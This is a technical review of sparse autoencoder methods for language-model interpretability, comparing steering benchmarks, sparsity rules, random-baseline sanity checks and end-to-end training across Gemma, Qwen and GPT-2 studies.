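Any token with a substantial probability has a low rank compared with a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands, so the bracket is nearly 1. In practice, the output score is the increase in probability of the most likely token on the list. Computing it takes one extra run of the model, about 6 seconds per latent.

A latent at layer 8 of one Gemma model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent at layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 promotes "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

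In samples of 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and 9B, high input scores usually appeared in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. Dictionaries trained on different layers may therefore get different steering scores even if they share a training objective.

### Gains from filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues then discarded latents with low output scores and repeated AxBench on the 9B model. They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement.

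| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At the strictest threshold, the filtered latents reached 87% of the published ReFT-r1 score at layer 20 (0.630) and beat it at layer 31 (0.401). But the improvement is two- to threefold only over the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues published, 0.191 and 0.140. Within the same experiment, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The unfiltered latents at layer 31 were already almost level with the published ReFT-r1 score, so most of the gain over the published SAE score there came from differences between the two experiments.

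One difference is the order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over a concept's answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer is rated 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. AxBench scores both answers 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2, even though neither answer combined the concept with the request. For the same ratings, the second method never gives a lower score than the first.

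Arad and colleagues also used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), a lower sampling temperature and instructions matched to the type of concept, such as mathematics problems for mathematical concepts. They attribute the higher unfiltered scores to the sample of instructions or to instability in the judge, but the other changes could matter as much.

Filtering also changes which concepts are scored. The supervised methods had to steer toward all 500 concepts at each layer, while the filtered SAE average covers only concepts whose latents passed. Those latents promote specific words, and concepts tied to specific words may be easier for every method. A fair comparison would rescore ReFT-r1 and the difference of means on the surviving concepts alone. Output scores still help predict which latents steer well, because random subsets of the same size did not improve steering in a separate test.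 That test is limited, though, because it measured success by counting the same 20 tokens that define the output score.

### Other ways of choosing latents

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), which covers steering with several latents at once, gives further evidence that activation is a poor guide to choosing latents. When latents were ranked by activation statistics, adding more of the top-ranked ones did not steadily improve steering on Gemma-2-2B. Some sets that kept the top half of the selection and drew the rest at random from nearby ranks did better than the original selection.

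Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether dictionaries whose latents are easier to describe also steer better. Across 90 SAEs on three models, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time.

They also proposed choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most probable next tokens. This criterion does not require the promoted tokens to match the concept. Latents chosen this way had steering scores that averaged 53% higher than those chosen by output score. However, the procedure sorts latents into tiers, tests subsets for steering and keeps the best subset for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of several results. Among the selected latents,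 the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions instead of only filtering the latents. They took their labels from the tags that users attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each pair of latent and tag, they proceeded as follows:

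1. They measured the share of tokens in each post on which the latent was active.
2. They counted the latent as detecting the topic if this share exceeded a threshold, and chose the threshold that best matched the tag.
3. They scored the match between detections and tags with a calibrated F1 score.
4. They discarded tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs for each forum.

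The calibrated F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN), with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP counts tagged posts the latent detects, FN tagged posts it misses, and FP untagged posts it wrongly detects. π is the share of posts with the tag, and Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so a false detection counts about ten times as much as a missed post. This favours high thresholds, and therefore latents that are active throughout a post on the topic rather than on a passing mention.

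They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 with the sparsest 131,000-latent Gemma Scope SAEs (L0 of about 10), using clamping with the error term added back. For each pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions. In each round of repeated cross-validation, they chose a strength on 15 instructions and scored it on the other 5.

On several forums, the average score was about level with the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues published, but below the score for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen plot these results without giving exact figures. A control with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as the SAEs in AxBench, so the improvement does not come simply from rerunning the benchmark.

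Removing the output score filter reduced the scores only modestly. Using SAEs with a higher L0 also made little difference. The L0 result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings, although Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a contrast. Wang and colleagues found that the link between interpretability and steering was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, which does not mean that those SAEs steer best.

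The method did not transfer to every model. Jørgensen and Hansen were unable to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs.

### Whether the comparison with LoRA is fair

Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench applied one strength to all latents, and they present choosing a strength for each latent as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues write in AxBench that they selected the best strength separately for every concept and method, so both studies tuned per latent. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more precisely, with 20 strengths instead of 14 and 15 instructions instead of 5, which should make the chosen strength more reliable. Tuning the difference of means the same way would probably raise its score too.

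A bigger difference between the studies is how they choose labels. AxBench chooses the concept first, and every method has to produce it. The newer study uses 50 pairs for each forum in which a latent already fits a tag unusually well. Even with only 100 eligible tags, a dictionary of 131,000 latents offers 13 million pairs to choose from. The high scores show that the best-matched latents in a large dictionary can steer, but not that the dictionary has a useful latent for a concept specified in advance.

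The tags are also simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer, and easier for a judge to recognise, than a description of several kinds of code syntax. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. They reran prompting but not LoRA, so the LoRA reference still comes from the old, harder concepts and different layers. A LoRA trained on the new labels would probably score higher too.

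The published LoRA score may be low even for the old concepts. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a rank-8 LoRA scored 0.914 on AxBench's 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original experiment. The two experiments tuned strength differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large makes "on par with LoRA" a weaker claim than it sounds.

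Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that easier labels don't fully explain the improvement in SAE steering. Of the three ratings, only the concept rating depends on the label. On that rating, the gap between SAE steering and prompting was wide with Neuronpedia's labels and nearly closed with theirs. Easier labels should help both methods, so the narrower gap suggests that the SAE latents matched their labels better. In a separate test that kept Neuronpedia's labels, the latents selected by their procedure steered better than random ones, even without the output score filter. Both the choice of latents and the choice of labels therefore matter. Most of the remaining gap to prompting is in the other two ratings, because strong steering damages fluency and relevance.

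The judge also adds noise. Jørgensen and Hansen show on-topic answers that it scored 0 for concept, including one in which a "spain" latent made the model write its code comments in Spanish. Because the total score is a harmonic mean, one such mistake reduces it to zero.

### Comparing two dictionaries by steering

Comparing training objectives with AxBench requires choosing which concepts to test, because two dictionaries rarely contain the same latents. Taking the concepts from one dictionary favours that dictionary, since it is certain to have a latent for each of them. Wang and colleagues avoided this by drawing 100 concepts from each SAE's own latents, but then one SAE may get an easier list than another.

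*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) compares SAEs with another unsupervised method, using a separate concept list for each, and trains a difference-of-means baseline on each list. This provides a way to correct for differences in difficulty between the lists. If the difference of means scores 0.40 on one dictionary's concepts and 0.25 on another's, the first list is probably easier, so a dictionary's lead over the difference of means on its own concepts is more informative than its raw score.

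Changing how latents and labels are chosen raised SAE scores by more than the average gap of 0.07 between SAEs and the difference of means in AxBench. If a new objective seems to improve steering by 0.1, that gain must hold when both dictionaries are tested with the same latent-selection rule, layer and judge.

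## Standard dictionaries: changes to the sparsity rule

Every dictionary in this section reconstructs the activation it reads. They differ mainly in the rule that limits how many latents are active, and most designs published before the nested one changed little else. A new training objective therefore has to improve the RAVEL, concept-removal and steering scores by more than a change to the sparsity rule alone can.

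### Six sparsity rules

The encoder first computes a raw value zᵢ = wᵢ · x + aᵢ for each latent. Each sparsity rule then turns these values into activations fᵢ and may add a penalty to the squared reconstruction error.

| Rule | Activation fᵢ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | max(0, zᵢ) | λ Σ fᵢ |
| P-annealing | max(0, zᵢ) | λ Σ fᵢᵖ, with p falling from 1 during training |
| Gated | max(0, exp(rᵢ) wᵢ · x + mᵢ) if zᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | λ Σ max(0, zᵢ), plus an auxiliary reconstruction term |
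| JumpReLU | zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0 | λ × number of active latents |
| TopK | zᵢ if it is among the token's k largest, otherwise 0 | none |
| BatchTopK | zᵢ if it is among the n × k largest in a batch of n tokens, otherwise 0 | none |

In the earlier example, with all biases at zero, "Paris" has raw values of 3.2 for France, −3.2 for Japan and 2.4 for city. The two positive latents reconstruct the activation exactly. The L1 penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate by pushing both values down. The other five rules are meant to limit the number of active latents without shrinking their values.

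P-annealing keeps the ReLU encoder and gradually lowers the exponent p in the sparsity penalty from 1. If the France and city latents have values of 3.0 and 2.2, the L1 penalty (p = 1) is 5.2λ. At p = 0.2 it is 2.4λ, and as p approaches 0 it approaches 2λ, which is λ times the number of active latents. Large values are then penalized hardly more than small ones, which reduces the pressure to shrink them during training.

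The Gated rule separates the decision to activate a latent from the choice of its value. With a bias aᵢ of −0.2, the city latent's gate value is 2.2, which opens the gate and counts towards the penalty. The latent's activation uses a separate scale rᵢ and offset mᵢ, and is the full 2.4 if both are zero. The auxiliary term trains the gate values to reconstruct the model's activation too, so that they stay informative. Because both parts share the weights wᵢ, a finished Gated encoder computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU encoder, and the two differ mostly in how they are trained.

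JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold θᵢ. With a threshold of 0.5, both "Paris" values pass unchanged, while a stray value of 0.26 on another token becomes zero. Counting active latents gives no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one near the threshold.

TopK sets L0 directly. With k = 2 it reconstructs "Paris" perfectly, and with k = 1 it keeps only the France latent and leaves a squared error of 5.76. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of active latents per token across the batch, so some tokens can use more than others. Suppose the batch also contains a token with the activation (0.3, 0.1), whose only positive raw value is 0.26 for France. With k = 1, TopK keeps one latent for each token, for a total squared error of 5.79. BatchTopK keeps two for "Paris" and none for the other token, which reduces the total to 0.10. After training, a fixed threshold replaces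 the ranking, so a token's activations do not depend on the other tokens in its batch.

Rules with a sparsity penalty require a search for the λ that gives the intended L0, although some JumpReLU implementations penalise the distance from a target L0 instead.

### Rankings on SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU with L1 did worse than every other design on all three disentanglement tests: RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). It also did worst on feature absorption. However, with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, ReLU dictionaries were the best at classifying text from a single latent, and they were about level with the others at removing dangerous biology knowledge from the model.

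The newer rules differed most clearly in how well the language model still worked when it ran on the reconstruction. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first four were about equal, and P-annealing and ReLU did worse.

That order does not hold on every other test. P-annealing consistently had less feature absorption than Gated, although its reconstructions were worse. A rule that reconstructs better therefore does not always separate concepts better, at least when the difference in reconstruction is small.

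ReLU's larger deficit may still come from poor reconstruction. Poor reconstruction lowers RAVEL scores because SAEBench omits the error term there, and it leaves part of a concept in place after deletion in SCR and TPP. A ReLU dictionary could therefore lose points on all three tests without mixing concepts more than the others do. The TopK dictionary that beat an L1 dictionary on GPT-2 Small also preserved far more of the model's correct answers, which fits this explanation. Comparing ReLU with the other rules at equal reconstruction error, as well as at equal L0, would help test it.

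### The effect of L0

RAVEL and TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400, but SCR scores did not follow this pattern and were sometimes best at moderate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse dictionary has to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. They recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise across the whole suite.

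RAVEL leaves out the error term. This omission favours denser dictionaries, so it may also explain why they score higher on RAVEL. TPP includes the error term, so denser dictionaries may instead score higher there because of a flaw in the test. A very dense untrained dictionary also did fairly well on TPP.

Raising L0 may also improve RAVEL scores only slightly once L0 is moderate. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and scored them with SAEBench's version of RAVEL. The score stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 as L0 rose from 160 to 320. Wang and colleagues, who ran SAEBench on their own dictionaries, report that RAVEL scores improved with L0 on the two Gemma models but were flatter on Qwen-2.5-3B, where both RAVEL and SCR became less reliable at the highest L0 values.

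Matching L0 is difficult. One of the Gated dictionaries that Wang and colleagues trained on Qwen had an L0 of about 72, although it was apparently in the group meant to have 80. This difference is probably too small to matter much, but a larger mismatch in the steep part of the RAVEL curve could be mistaken for an advantage of one sparsity rule.

### The effect of width

Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better, and language models can describe their individual latents more easily, but with most sparsity rules they score worse on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues averaged each design's scores over L0 values from 40 to 200. They found that SCR generally fell as width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents for the designs without nesting, and generally improved for the nested design. Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, which use JumpReLU, also do worse on SCR, TPP and absorption at larger widths,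 up to a million latents.

The most likely cause is feature splitting, in which a wide dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. If "female" splits into separate latents for women in medicine, teaching and law, deleting a fixed number of latents removes less of the concept.

A simpler explanation for the drop in scores with width is that 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by comparing dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents at every deletion size from 5 to 500, and most designs without nesting still got worse with width. The plain ReLU design was an exception and improved, though from the lowest scores of any design. The check is limited because it deleted the same number of latents at both widths. Deleting 20 latents from the narrow dictionary and 80 from the wide one would test the explanation more directly.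 The check also relies partly on SCR scores at k of 50 or more, which Chanin's audit found unreliable.

### Steering with five sparsity rules

AxBench tested only JumpReLU dictionaries. Wang and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries with 16,384 latents each, 18 for each of five sparsity rules (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU). They trained them on one middle layer of each of three models, at L0 values of about 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820. The table gives each model's average AxBench steering score over all five rules, without selecting latents and with two ways of selecting them.

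| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in model's confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Without latent selection, the average scores are close to the 0.165 that SAEs scored in the original AxBench and to the scores of unsteered models in a later study. Changing the sparsity rule or L0 did not raise the averages above that range, but choosing better latents from the same dictionaries at least doubled the score under the confidence criterion.

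The gain over output-score selection in the table is also smaller than the 53% that Wang and colleagues report. The average score rises by 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models, or 30% overall. The 53% may be an average of the percentage gains of individual dictionaries, which would give extra weight to those with very low starting scores.

No sparsity rule dominated the steering results after selection. BatchTopK and Gated dictionaries often had the largest percentage gains, while TopK's were more mixed. Wang and colleagues call BatchTopK's gains the most stable. But these gains are relative to each dictionary's own score without selection. A dictionary that goes from 0.05 to 0.20 gains 300%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100% but ends with twice the score.

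The correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30 over all 90 dictionaries and varied with both the sparsity rule and L0. It was 0.42 for JumpReLU, 0.39 for TopK, 0.36 for ReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and −0.20 for Gated. With only 18 dictionaries per rule, randomly shuffling the scores gives correlations between about −0.35 and 0.35 in 95% of cases, so Gated's negative correlation is no evidence that it behaves differently from the other rules.

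Grouping the dictionaries by L0 comes closer to a comparison of rules, because each group contains all five.

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is clearly outside the range expected by chance. At higher L0 values, the interpretability of a dictionary's latents is a poor predictor of how well it steers. Each group also mixes three language models, so differences between the models may account for some of these correlations.

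### Dictionaries with random parts

If RAVEL rewards a dictionary for learning meaningful directions, a dictionary that cannot learn them should do badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by restricting one part of the dictionary and training the rest as usual, on 500 million tokens. They used three restrictions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value.
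- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

The table shows RAVEL disentangle scores at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and an L0 of 160, as the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. Explained variance, shown here for BatchTopK, is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

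| Version | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.722 ± 0.046 | 0.852 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 ± 0.038 | 0.739 ± 0.038 | 0.785 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 ± 0.027 | 0.623 ± 0.024 | 0.475 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.562 ± 0.027 | 0.591 ± 0.027 | 0.430 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained dictionaries. For causal editing, their name for the RAVEL test, their abstract reports 0.73 for the baselines against 0.72 for the trained dictionaries. Only the soft-frozen decoder matches, however. An intervention with no effect would score 0.5, and the completely frozen versions gained clearly less above that level: the frozen encoders achieved roughly 60% of the trained dictionaries' gain and the frozen decoders about a third. In the study's own tests, the trained dictionaries scored significantly higher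 in 20 of 30 comparisons across all models and layers. At layer 12, the soft-frozen versions were the only baselines that did not score significantly lower than the trained dictionaries.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A decoder direction that keeps 0.8 of its length along its random starting direction can put the remaining 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the decoder adds up many latents, their random parts could partly cancel, so the learned parts would make up more of the sum. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of about 10⁻³¹⁶ that any of the decoder's 73,728 directions can reach a given feature direction, but their calculation concerns only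 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to that feature.

Results under a stricter limit partly support this interpretation. The BatchTopK score was 0.712 with a minimum similarity of 0.9 and 0.681 with a minimum of 0.95. Even at 0.95, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.31 with a real feature. Scores fell slowly as the limit tightened, then dropped to 0.56 when the directions could not change at all.

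The frozen decoders' scores above 0.5 remain a problem for using RAVEL to measure learned features. If the test omits the error term, as SAEBench does, an empty intervention on a dictionary that explains only 43% of the variance would probably score below 0.5, so these dictionaries do allow some real control over attributes. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the trained encoder picks out useful combinations from a large supply of random directions. The mask also contributes, since it has one trainable number for each of 73,728 latents and can represent an attribute such as country by combining many directions that individually mean nothing. A dictionary with random directions or random encoder weights can therefore score around 0.6 on RAVEL.

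The experiments on other layers are much less informative. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained dictionaries scored 0.51, and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B they scored 0.53. The restricted versions scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Scores this close to 0.5 suggest that almost no intervention worked, though Korznikov and colleagues interpret them as evidence that their findings are consistent across models. By these layers the model may already have moved the information away from the entity's last token, as Chaudhary and Geiger observed in GPT-2 Small.

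### Differences between seeds

The standard deviations in the table are much larger than the noise from scoring the same dictionary repeatedly, which Chanin put at 0.001 to 0.003 for the RAVEL disentangle score. With a standard deviation of 0.049 and three seeds per design, two designs must differ by about 2.78 × 0.049 × √(2/3) = 0.11 for the gap to be reliable. BatchTopK and JumpReLU differ by 0.002, so the experiment gives no sign that one rule is better, but it could have missed a real difference of several hundredths.

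This estimate may be too pessimistic. Korznikov and colleagues gave all models the same initialisation and the same order of training data. If a seed tends to raise or lower every design's score together, the gaps between designs vary less across seeds than the scores do. Publishing the gap for each seed would show whether this happens.

### Recovering known features

The choice of sparsity rule makes a much bigger difference on artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each dictionary the correct width and L0, then counted how many true directions had a close match in the decoder.

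When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost none, and only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. Both dictionaries still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were far rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent features. All the designs explained about 71% of the variance in that case, so reconstruction quality did not reflect the difference in recovery.

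TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. At k = 20, the average similarity between true directions and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.32 for BatchTopK. At k = 100, it was 0.83, 0.50 and 0.49. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents for every token, which leaves fewer alternative solutions that reconstruct equally well.

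They found no comparable advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where TopK dictionaries with random parts were again competitive with the trained version. They attribute TopK's lead to the simplified data. The synthetic activations are indeed more crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions for the real dictionaries. Alternatively, TopK may find better features in language models but RAVEL may be too insensitive to detect the improvement, and neither experiment can rule this out.

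### Replacing the one-step encoder

All six rules start from the same raw values, which the encoder computes in one step. This step is error-prone when directions overlap. Suppose the directions for "France" and "Europe" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an activation contains only "France" at strength 1. An encoder whose weights match the decoder directions gives raw values of 1 for "France" and 0.8 for "Europe", and a threshold low enough to catch weak features keeps both. A better procedure would subtract the part of the "Europe" value that "France" already accounts for, which leaves 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. Statisticians call this *explaining away*.

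*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, a dictionary built around this idea. BeFOND has no encoder. It starts with an estimate of the probability rᵢ that each latent is on, compares the resulting reconstruction with the activation, and revises all the probabilities together over several steps. The paper also proves that an encoder that applies a fixed function to a single projection of the activation, such as a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, cannot in general compute the correct probabilities when directions overlap. TopK makes latents compete, but by rank rather than overlap.

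BeFOND's sparsity rule is a cost for departing from each latent's usual rate of activity πᵢ:

β Σ [ rᵢ ln(rᵢ/πᵢ) + (1 − rᵢ) ln((1 − rᵢ)/(1 − πᵢ)) ]

BeFOND's penalty for activating a latent is β ln 100, or 4.6β, if the latent is usually active on 1% of tokens, and 2.3β if it is usually active on 10%. JumpReLU's penalty is the same for both. BeFOND also adjusts how fast each direction learns according to how rarely its latent is active, because in ordinary training a rare latent's direction receives few updates and improves slowly.

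Vafaii and colleagues report that BeFOND beat BatchTopK, nested BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on RAVEL at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its score kept improving as width grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the others levelled off. On a separate test of detecting concepts with few latents, the widest BeFOND dictionary, trained on about 6 million tokens, matched Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width trained on 8 billion. Because Gemma Scope was trained on so many tokens, too little training alone is unlikely to explain why its SCR scores fall at larger widths.

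BeFOND changes the penalty, the way it computes activations and the way it learns directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sparsity rule. In earlier experiments cited by Vafaii and colleagues, replacing a finished SAE's encoder with an iterative procedure did not close the gap in feature recovery, so better learning of the directions may account for much of the gain. RAVEL scores also varied considerably between seeds in the random-baseline study, so BeFOND's lead needs testing across several retrained dictionaries.

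### What the rule adds at equal L0 and width

The best direct estimate of the difference between the newer rules is the RAVEL gap of 0.002 between BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but given the variation between seeds, the true difference could be as large as about 0.1 in either direction. The strongest evidence that the sparsity rule matters is that ReLU with an L1 penalty consistently scores low on RAVEL, SCR and TPP, though its poor reconstruction may be the cause.

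A new objective paired with TopK could therefore beat a ReLU dictionary with an L1 penalty on all three tests even if the objective contributed nothing. Isolating the objective's effect requires a comparison dictionary that uses the same sparsity rule and is trained from several seeds.

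## End-to-end dictionaries: training on the model's output

Standard dictionaries minimise squared error, which treats all deviations of the same size equally, but the later layers of a language model are far more sensitive to some of these deviations than to others. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson et al., 2024) reports that when activations were perturbed in random directions, changes of the same length differed in their effect on the prediction loss by up to a factor of 1,000. End-to-end training penalises an error only to the extent that it changes the model's predictions.

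### The two losses

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed two versions. Both run the language model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the activation at layer l. The model's weights stay frozen. If y is the normal run's next-token probabilities and ŷ the second run's, the two losses are:

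end-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ fᵢ

end-to-end with later layers: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ fᵢ + (β / (L − l)) Σₖ ‖â(k) − a(k)‖²

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different. φ Σ fᵢ is the usual L1 penalty. In the second loss, a(k) and â(k) are the activations at layer k in the two runs, β is a weight, L is the number of layers, and the sum covers only layers after l.

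Neither loss contains the local reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², although later descriptions often include it. Chaudhary and Geiger describe the KL term as an addition to the standard loss, and Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, describes the method as KL plus squared error throughout training. Braun and colleagues mention adding a local term but did not try it.

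In the earlier two-entry example, "Paris" has the activation (0, 4). Suppose the later layers depend only on its component along the France direction (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary that activates just the France latent, at 3.2, outputs (1.92, 2.56). The squared error is 5.76, which the standard loss penalises heavily, but the KL term is zero because the model's predictions do not change. End-to-end training would therefore not push this dictionary to learn a "city" latent.

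### Fewer latents for the same predictions

Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small with each of the three losses. Each dictionary had 46,080 latents, a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, and was trained on about 400 million tokens. Replacing the activation with a dictionary's reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss, which is normally 3.139. The table compares dictionaries that raise it by similar amounts.

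| Layer | Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end with later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Standard | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
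| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end with later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The end-to-end dictionaries needed 47 to 62% fewer active latents per token and 15 to 56% fewer latents overall. Giving the standard dictionary more latents or twice as much text did not noticeably close the gap. Because the sparsity rule, width and data were the same, the gain comes from the objective. However, end-to-end training optimises almost exactly the quantity that improved, and these results don't measure whether the latents separate one concept from another. End-to-end training also took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

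### Reasons to expect better disentanglement

A standard dictionary may devote many latents to variation that the model hardly uses. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a cluster that contained 593 latents from the standard dictionary but only 2 from the dictionary also trained to match later layers. The latents in this cluster point away from the direction along which activations vary most. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with its value from unrelated text, at every token but the first, changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01. Training that ignores such variation could leave more latents for attributes such as a city's country.

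End-to-end latents also seem to split less. For each latent, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the closest other decoder direction in the same dictionary. At layer 6, the average was 0.166 higher for the standard dictionary than for the end-to-end one, and 0.04 higher than for the version that matches later layers. In one region of the layer 6 dictionaries, the standard dictionary had separate latents for "killed by", "directed by" and "posted by", while the latents trained on the output and later layers fired on "by" in general. If a concept occupies fewer latents, deleting 20 latents should remove more of it.

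### Reasons to expect worse disentanglement

Many different activations can lead to the same prediction, so an end-to-end dictionary can preserve the output with activations that the model never produces. At layer 6, the end-to-end dictionary's reconstructions were on average only 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for the standard dictionary and 56% for the version that matches later layers. The model still works with these shorter vectors because it rescales each activation before passing it to a layer. But later layers add their outputs to the shortened vector, which changes the balance between old and new information. The activations at every later layer were also much further from the originals than with a standard dictionary. Matching the later layers largely removed this difference by the end of the model.

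Two runs with the plain end-to-end loss and different random seeds also learned quite different directions, whereas standard dictionaries and those trained to match later layers were fairly consistent between seeds. If several sets of latents preserve the output equally well, a lower loss is weak evidence that any of them corresponds to the model's own variables.

A more basic problem is that training the dictionary to match the model's output on unedited text does not directly train it to separate attributes. A single latent for "France, where people speak French" preserves every prediction about Paris just as well as separate country and language latents would. Only the sparsity penalty differs between the two, and it is lower for the combined latent.

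End-to-end latents may not even have more effect on the model's output than standard ones. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) added decoder directions of varying lengths to activations at layer 6 and measured the change in predictions over about 2 million tokens, using Braun and colleagues' dictionaries at an L0 of about 30. The plain end-to-end latents changed the output least. The latents trained to match later layers had less effect than standard ones at short lengths, and the difference shrank at greater lengths. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through the space, and so resemble random directions, to which the model is less sensitive. They caution that comparing dictionaries at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end dictionaries explain more of the model's performance at a given L0.

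### The RAVEL comparison on GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger ran the RAVEL test on both kinds of end-to-end dictionary. GPT-2 Small recalls facts poorly, so their prompts began with five examples, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". They kept the 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent the model knew. Pairing every city with every other, and with itself, gives 1,600 swaps that target the country and 1,600 that target the continent. They used 70% of the swaps to train the masks, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. They let the same cities appear in training and testing to give the dictionaries the best chance of doing well.

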